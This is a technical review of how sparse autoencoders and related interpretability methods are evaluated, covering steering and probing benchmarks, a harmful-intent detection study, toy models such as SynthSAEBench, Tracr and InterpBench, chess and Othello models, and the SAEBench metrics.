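Here $TP$ counts the tagged posts that the latent catches, $FN$ the tagged posts it misses, and $FP$ the untagged posts it wrongly flags. With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, which isn't comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set $w$ as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag that actually appears on one in a hundred, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This weighting favors latents that are rarely active on posts without the tag.

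They ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Then they tune the steering strength for each latent more finely than AxBench did, using 20 instructions to choose among 20 values.

At several of the sites, the SAE latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but still worse than prompting. In one example, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French with its "alcohol" latent turned up. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge scored this answer 1.5 out of 2.

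This result doesn't establish that the SAE matches LoRA. The LoRA score is the one AxBench published for its own concepts, and nobody trained a LoRA for "alcohol" or "dinosaur". The tags also seem easier than the old descriptions, since prompting scored clearly higher on them, and LoRA might well have done so too. The SAE also had an advantage because its latents were the 50 best matches from a dictionary of 131,000. Although the latents may be unsupervised, the pipeline uses labelled posts to choose among them.

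Easier tags can't explain the whole result, though, because the pipeline finds better latents as well as better labels. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for whether the concept appears in the answer, whereas easier tags alone should have helped both methods. The selected latents also steered better than random ones even with the old descriptions.

More surprisingly, removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. A good match with a tag was usually enough to find a latent that steers. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering. The results probably differ because AxBench needed a latent for every one of its 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the few that matched best.

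Their outputs also show some mistakes by AxBench's judge. With the "cavalry" latent turned up, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse in it. With the "spain" latent turned up, it wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish. The judge gave both outputs 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some outputs higher than the judge did, but the trial showed no clear bias against any method.

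Jørgensen and Hansen's result corrects the impression AxBench left, because some latents in these SAE dictionaries steer very well. However, they call steering with latents "controlled damage", and they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs. AxBench tested steering toward any concept a person might choose, and supervised methods keep their lead on that task.

### 113 tasks with ordinary labels

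Researchers have tested detection much more broadly. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks include telling whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a tweet is happy.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, but researchers hoped they would put that information in a more useful form. A probe trained on a handful of examples can easily fit a chance pattern in the activation's thousands of raw numbers. It should be less likely to do so when it is limited to a few latents that each stand for a concept.

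To build an SAE probe, the researchers run the activation of a text's last token through the SAE, keep the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the two classes, and train a logistic regression on them. They compare this probe with a logistic regression on the raw activation and with four other standard classifiers.

Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data would flatter whichever side had more entries. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagine a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They run this with and without SAE probes in the quiver. An SAE probe got picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly. (An extra option can hurt in this way when it looks best on the validation data by luck.)

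That comparison used plenty of clean data, where nobody expected SAEs to do well, so the researchers made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, made one class as rare as 5%. Adding SAE probes to the quiver did not meaningfully improve results at any setting in either case, although in some settings the practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupted the validation labels too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

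In the last condition, the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. On eight datasets, the researchers translated the test texts, altered the names in them, or used deliberately difficult versions. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent that did this with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one, which its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate.

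Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How a weak baseline can make SAEs look good

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so it could pick up evidence from every token. For a fair comparison, they also took the highest value of each raw activation dimension. But a single dimension seldom means anything on its own, so these maximum values make a poor baseline.

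Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. It learns two vectors, $q$ for which tokens matter and $v$ for what to look for in them, and scores a text by

$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the softmax turns the first set of dot products into weights that add up to 1. When SAE probes and baselines both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could read the whole text and the baselines still couldn't, they won on 19.6%. Once the baselines could read the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

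*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

Another case was a dataset of human and AI-written texts, which a single SAE latent could tell apart with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent was mostly active on punctuation, which revealed a flaw in the dataset, that the AI texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. The researchers could have found this flaw without an SAE, because an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

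The one result that still looks like a win for SAEs concerns CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. This is less impressive than it sounds because, with only two possible answers, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence whenever it disagrees with the label. Any classifier that fits the labels loosely will therefore do well on those sentences. On the whole test set, the latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate.

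### Detecting harmful intent

Most of those 113 tasks have little to do with safety. In a 2025 post of negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report training probes on Gemma 2 9B for a safety-related task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

They chose examples that are hard to classify by dangerous words alone. Some harmful requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The shifted test set used other sources, jailbreaks that the probes had not been trained on, and new harmless wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014, and the shifted test set had 3,850.

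An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

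They suspected that the SAEs' training text contained too little chat, since it didn't include the model's own replies. Further training on real conversations closed only about half the gap.

In another experiment, the team traced some of the lost information to the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. They compared a linear probe trained on the reconstruction with one trained on the activation itself. On ordinary test data, the probe on the reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower in AUROC. On the shifted set it scored 0.048 lower, a gap about 27 times as large. The SAE had discarded information that mattered when the prompts changed, but anyone who had checked it only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it lost almost nothing.

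SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and it turned out that only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, though they also cite Kantamneni's evidence that simpler methods can find such flaws.

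The baseline scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a meaningful amount. But the team had set a lower standard in advance, and would have counted it as a good sign if SAEs had come close while working in a different way.

### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Smith and colleagues became less sure afterwards that even an ideal SAE should win this comparison. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. An SAE with a clean latent for every concept would also have clean latents for misleading ones, like question marks, so there is no reason to expect a probe restricted to a few latents to use the right ones.

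The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made this objection in an exchange about the post. He would not expect probes on a few latents to generalise much better even if the SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. A fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and exclude the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model reading the descriptions. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of them, far less than the SAE probes had lost through the shift.

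Neel Nanda, who worked on both negative results, replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He argued that either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to find it, and in both cases a user can't rely on the SAE to detect it.

Another commenter thought the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the human concept of harmful intent 98% of the time. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while a good SAE would find the model's and score lower against those labels. The practical advice for flagging harmful requests is still to train a linear probe.

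Linear probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts. In its toy example, the training data pairs the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes can fail on the missing pair. SAEs fail too, even with full supervision. Sparse coding works. For each activation, it searches for a sparse combination of directions that explains it, whereas an SAE makes a single pass through its encoder. So sparse dictionaries may be a sounder idea than the SAE's way of using them.

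### Concepts nobody thought to label

Every test so far begins with a concept that somebody has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the whole pattern of results. SAEs do badly at detection and steering, where the concept is an input, because other tools can use the labels or the instruction directly. In discovery, the concept is the output, so a supervised probe can't be used.

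Their best example comes from Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "starving rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that it was worth looking for.

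Bad latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If an SAE latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without using the latent. A latent that misses half of all protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it might still lead to a true hypothesis.

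The main quantitative evidence comes from a method by Movva and others for finding which concepts in a text predict some outcome, such as clicks on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, picks the latents that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models, word counts, or using the embeddings without an SAE. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva also co-led the position paper, so the case for discovery rests partly on its advocates' own method. The result shows that SAEs can find patterns in texts such as headlines, but it provides little evidence about whether they reveal how a language model works.

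A closer test for safety purposes is model diffing, which means finding how two models' behaviour differs without being told what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that there had been no systematic comparison of methods and no agreed way to score them. They propose scoring the differences a method reports by whether they hold up on new data, how interesting they are, and how abstract they are. They find that an SAE-based method performs about as well as an improved baseline in which a language model describes the differences in words, though the baseline usually finds more abstract differences.

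That is a better result for SAEs than any in detection, because they at least matched the competing method. But it weakens the argument that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery, since the test rewarded methods for suggesting something new, and a language model did as well without labels or a dictionary.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people will think the important problems involve known concepts. Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to find examples that separate a model saying what it believes from one saying what it thinks a person believes, if the two nearly always match. A supervised method then has no clean labels to learn from, even though people already know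 what the problem is.

Marks's own example was a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues used SAE latents to remove the gender information without any data that separated gender from occupation. Just deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on a harder one.

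## What can be learned from toy models whose inner workings are known?

When an SAE performs worse than a probe on a real language model, its defenders can argue that the model may not use the concept that people labelled, or may not represent it as a direction. Nobody can check this in a real model, but researchers can in a toy model because they build it with a known answer, either as a set of artificial activations or as a network that runs a known algorithm.

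### Activations with a known recipe

There is no language model in SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Instead, a program makes vectors of 768 numbers by adding up directions from a fixed list of 16,384:

$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Most of the $c_i$ are zero, since on average only 34 features are active at once. The SAE receives only the vectors $a$, and the researchers keep the directions and strengths to check its results against.

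Toy data of this kind often had fewer than ten features, all independent. SynthSAEBench adds complications that real activations probably have too. One is superposition. 768 dimensions can't hold 16,384 perpendicular directions, so each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

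Feature frequencies have a long tail, like word frequencies in English. Base probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Some features also tend to occur together, because the program draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve, correlates some of these numbers, and activates every feature whose number passes that feature's threshold.

Finally, 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees, in which a parent has up to four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two siblings are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" might both be children of "animal".

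The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features. This is deliberate, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to have a latent for everything the model represents.

### Two ways to compare an SAE with the answer key

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE found the right directions. It pairs latents with features, one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, and then takes the average:

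$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. All directions have length one, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. A perfect SAE scores 1. A dictionary of random directions would score above 0, because with so many features in 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 with one of them.

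F1 measures whether a latent is active at the right times. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents.

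### Feature absorption, worked through

Feature absorption occurs when, for example, an "elephant" latent also encodes that the word begins with e, so the "begins with e" latent doesn't activate on that word. An example with two features shows why training produces absorption and how it affects the scores.

Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and always have strength 1, and B is active only when A is. Every activation is then zero, A, or A + B. These are two dictionaries that an SAE could learn:

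| | Latents "A" and "B" | Latents "A" and "A plus B" |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active when only A is present | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active when both are present | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values when both are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the wrong one uses fewer latents and has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training pushes toward it. Its "A plus B" latent points halfway between the two features, along $(A + B)/\sqrt{2}$, and has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with B. The "A" latent matches A exactly, so the MCC is (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85.

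The "A" latent has the right direction, but it is now a worse detector. Suppose A is present 25% of the time and B 5% of the time. The latent is inactive whenever B is present, so it detects only 80% of the appearances of A, and its F1 is 0.89. The "A plus B" latent is active exactly when B is present, so its F1 as a detector of B is 1. Its direction is as close to A as to B, but its F1 as a detector of A would be 0.33. So F1 can depend heavily on which feature a latent is paired with.

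In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. Feature A was present 25% of the time, and features B, C and D were present 5% of the time each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then allowed B to be active only with A and changed nothing else. The SAE still recovered C and D perfectly, but in place of A and B it learned "A, except when B is present" and "A plus B".

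The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activates instead. This second latent is only about a fifth as similar as the first to the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

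To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed the "short" latent. That hurt the correct answer far more than removing any other latent. Removing everything in the latent except its "starts with S" part had no significant effect.

They tested hundreds of language-model SAEs, and all had some absorption. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place.

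The researchers could see from the real SAE that the latent missed "short", but they would have had trouble explaining why from that SAE alone. The toy data was useful because it let them change the hierarchy and nothing else.

### The best reconstruction and the worst dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, with five random seeds at each sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. A researcher who compared these designs by reconstruction at a given L0, as was usual before 2025, would have wrongly picked Matching Pursuit.

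A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation four times, using its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048, and all 4,096. This pushes general features into the early latents and makes absorption harder. In the example with A and B, suppose the smallest set has just one latent. That latent must also help reconstruct activations that contain B, so it can't turn off when B appears. Its direction will probably tilt slightly towards B, because no other latent in that set can represent B, so this design doesn't give a perfect dictionary either.

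A Matching Pursuit SAE replaces the encoder with a search. It picks the latent whose direction is closest to the activation's, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. This sounds like an improvement because sparse coding, which also searches, worked in a case from the previous section where the SAE's single pass failed.

To see what goes wrong, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between the directions, which should make the activations harder to reconstruct, and for the other designs it did. But the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better as the overlap grew, while their MCC and F1 fell. On a real model, whose true features are unknown, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress. The search apparently exploits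 chance overlaps. When directions are crowded together, some latent will nearly always point partly towards the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, and using it lowers the error whether or not it corresponds to a feature.

The best average F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE, while supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, but the probes' AUROC of 0.9999 shows that a linear method can find the information. At a higher L0, more latents are active, so they detect more of the features' appearances but also produce more false positives.

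One objection is that an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features, so it has to mix some of them to keep the reconstruction error down. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say it is the problem that needs solving, since SAEs for language models are in the same position. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the gap between 0.88 and a perfect score reflects the small dictionary as well as hierarchy and overlap.

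### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can use artificial activations to test whether a method finds features, but these activations contain no circuits because no network computes anything from them. To test circuit-finding methods, researchers need a network that runs a known algorithm.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler for building models whose inner workings are known. The compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to these two kinds of layer.

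One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks.

Tracr traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It turns each operation on single tokens into an MLP block, which often works as a lookup table, and each operation that combines tokens into an attention head. It then arranges these blocks and heads in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, gives each variable its own part of the activation, perpendicular to the others, and writes out the weights without any training. In the compiled x-counter, activations have 14 entries, of which 12 hold the input,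 one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

Tracr compiles a known program into a transformer's weights, which gives researchers a complete and correct explanation of the network. But most of the network's weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read Tracr's weights and write out the original program. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of tests and wrote an equivalent one in more than 70%. A method that can explain such regular weights may be of no use on the weights of ordinary networks.

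Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. The x-counter worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy when compressed, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original network stored each number's target position as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed network seems to have switched to storing it as a single quantity. It still sorted correctly, but the original program no longer accurately described how it did so.

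### Training a network to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 trained transformers whose inner workings are still known. Each is an ordinary-looking transformer trained to work the same way inside as a Tracr network. Most do small tasks, such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam by its keywords, and one does a simplified version of the "Alice and Bob went to the store" task.

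The training relies on swaps. The researchers run the network on one input, $b$, but replace the activation of a component $V$ with the one it would have on another input, $s$. Call the resulting output $\text{Swap}(M, b, s, V)$. If $V$ is part of the planned circuit, they make the same swap in the Tracr network and penalise any difference between the two outputs. If $V$ isn't part of the circuit, the swap shouldn't matter, so they penalise

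$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{Swap}(M, b, s, V)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. A third penalty makes the network give correct answers when nothing has been swapped.

Gupta and colleagues added a penalty to an earlier training method to discourage components outside the planned circuit from affecting the output. Without the penalty, the circuit did its job, but other components also affected the output, so the circuit wasn't the whole explanation. With it, the effect of swapping those components fell almost to zero. The weights also look natural. For one task, their distribution diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version.

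Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method ranks a network's connections and is scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The best-known method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, tests each connection by intervening on it, and drops those with little effect. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The last column gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on another randomly chosen network, so 0.5 would be a tie.

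| Method | How it chooses | ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to keep | 0.74 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several points | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | 0.54 |

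ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and component-level subnetwork probing. Its lead over the other two methods was tiny, and for EAP with integrated gradients the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to establish that.

ACDC and subnetwork probing had looked about equally good in earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people found by hand. But hand-found circuits are a poor standard for judging these methods. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the hand-found circuit for the Alice and Bob task in GPT-2 small affect the output more than some components inside it.

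Even the planted circuits fail some intervention tests. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its average had almost no effect, but setting it to zero had a large effect for some components. This may be because zeros push the network into states it never normally reaches, or because the circuits are slightly incomplete.

EAP may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues built the answer key, not because it is bad at finding circuits. It depends on gradients, which are very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test.

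Researchers still use both Tracr and InterpBench models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to study when two networks have the same explanation.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models whose inner workings were learned from game records rather than planted by researchers. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, never a board. Still, the chess model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time, which would be hard to achieve without keeping track of the pieces.

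Models trained on board games fall between toy models and real ones. They develop their own inner workings during training, but people can compute the exact position after every move and check SAE latents against it. For chess, there are 768 basic facts to check, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as whether there is a white knight on f3.

Karvonen and colleagues give each SAE two scores. For coverage, they find the single latent that best detects each fact and average the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they use one set of games to find every latent that is right about some fact at least 95% of the time when it is active. Then they rebuild the boards of other games by assuming that a fact is true whenever any of its latents is active, and compute F1 again. These are the best scores for the basic facts:

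| | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The untrained model is a control. It has the same design as the trained model but random weights, and SAEs score very low on it, so the higher scores on the trained model must come from something it learned.

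The gap between coverage and reconstruction is large. Together, the SAE latents contain most of the information about the board, but there usually isn't one latent that means "knight on f3". More likely there are several, each active in only one kind of position with a knight there. Absorption would produce this pattern, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test for it. The reconstruction score is encouraging for someone who wants to read the board from the SAE, but the coverage score is discouraging for someone who wants to find a single latent for the knight.

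The board scores also showed a difference between SAEs that looked equally good on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the board scores than those with 4,096.

In the chess example, the answer key describes the board, not the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about what determines the correct answer in the data from ground truth about what the model relies on, which may differ. The probes show that the chess model's activations encode the board, but not that the model divides it into the answer key's 768 facts.

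In a chess model, SAE latents usually track "my king" and "your king", depending on whose turn it is, instead of the white king and the black king. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when the two descriptions agree. Without this adjustment, good latents would have scored badly for reasons unrelated to the SAE. Nobody knows how many similar adjustments are missing from evaluations on ordinary text.

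### How much carries over to real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, which is true by design in SynthSAEBench. If SAEs can't recover the directions there, it is hard to see why they would on a language model, where the assumption may be false. This is the best argument for toy models. Because SAEs also fail on exactly the kind of features they were designed for, people can no longer use the excuse at the start of this section and blame all of the failures on language models having strange features.

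A method's failure on a toy model suggests it will fail on real models only if the toy is no harder in the ways that matter to the method. EAP may have failed InterpBench because the gradients were unusually small, in which case we can learn little from its failure about ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues go too far when they say that methods which fail on their benchmark won't give faithful results on the best language models. SynthSAEBench could have a similar problem, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap. If real features overlap much less than the benchmark's, SAEs might do better on real activations than on artificial ones.

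Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly deal with this by varying the settings. When they changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the family trees, Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. But when feature strengths varied a lot, the plain SAE with a penalty on the sum of its latent values, which usually does badly, had the best MCC.

SynthSAEBench also reproduces several results from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction, and probes outperform SAEs. Two leading designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, perform almost the same as each other, both on the benchmark and on language models. This is decent evidence that the toy model resembles real models in some ways. The evidence would be stronger if the toy results had come first, because the designers already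 knew what a realistic benchmark should show. The finding that Matching Pursuit exploits overlap is new, but nobody can confirm it directly on a language model, whose true features are unknown.

Passing a toy test is much weaker evidence. A method could recover all 16,384 directions and still fail on a language model whose features aren't single directions, aren't sparse, or don't divide neatly into separate items. Some features in language models seem to be arranged in circles, for example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also worry about "unknown unknowns", which no one can put into a synthetic dataset.

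Tests on compiled programs are also limited, because these programs differ from real models. Tracr's variables are discrete, and its attention heads either select a token or don't, while circuits in language models often make some next words slightly more likely and others slightly less. Tracr also assigns each variable to particular entries of the activation, so a method that reads the entries one at a time could pass even though it mostly fails on real models. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have, so even a failure could be misleading.

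Toy data is more reliable for testing metrics, because a metric that penalizes the true dictionary is faulty whatever real models are like. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench for this purpose.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, think that benchmarks like InterpBench are too controlled for us to learn much from them about the strongest models. They propose a competition in which entrants are given a hard mathematics problem that a model has solved, and have to predict from the model's internals whether it will also solve altered versions. The organisers can check the predictions by running the model, so they don't need to know anything about its features or circuits. But an entrant could win without explaining how the model solves the problems. In a first trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right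 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

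## What do SAE benchmark suites measure, and can their scores be trusted?

People who train SAEs on ordinary language models have no list of true features to check them against. To show that a new design is better, they usually compare it with older ones on the SAEBench suite. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because a bad dictionary can score well on the curve of reconstruction against L0. They used its eight metrics to score over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000.

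SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a wider range of qualities. An SAE with a high score is therefore good compared with other SAEs, but it may still be worse than a probe.

### The eight metrics

Loss recovered is the old measure of how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The other seven metrics measure properties of the latents.

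Automated interpretability tests whether people could describe the latents in words. GPT-4o-mini reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of these do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. For a latent that is rarely active, answering "inactive" every time would score about 10/14, or 0.71. A typical Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.84, only about 0.13 higher.

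K-sparse probing uses the same kind of SAE probe as Kantamneni and colleagues, but trains it on only k latents (1, 2 or 5). The 35 tasks come from five datasets and include identifying a file's programming language or a person's profession from their biography. With k = 1, the score shows whether the SAE has a single latent for the concept.

The absorption metric measures feature absorption in latents that represent first letters, such as "starts with S". A supervised probe finds a direction for each letter. The metric then computes what share of the SAE's contribution to that direction comes from latents other than the letter's main ones. SAEBench reports one minus this share, so a higher score is better.

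RAVEL tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact without changing related ones, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The researchers run the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and have the model complete sentences about Paris. The "cause" score is how often the targeted fact changes, the "isolation" score is how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, while a large Gemma Scope SAE scored about 0.71.

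The unlearning metric measures how well an SAE can be used to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model. The researchers find latents that are often active on texts about dangerous biology and rarely active on Wikipedia, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE scores well if the model then fails questions about dangerous biology but still correctly answers at least 99% of the unrelated questions it answered correctly before. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the existing unlearning tests, so the score covers only one subject.

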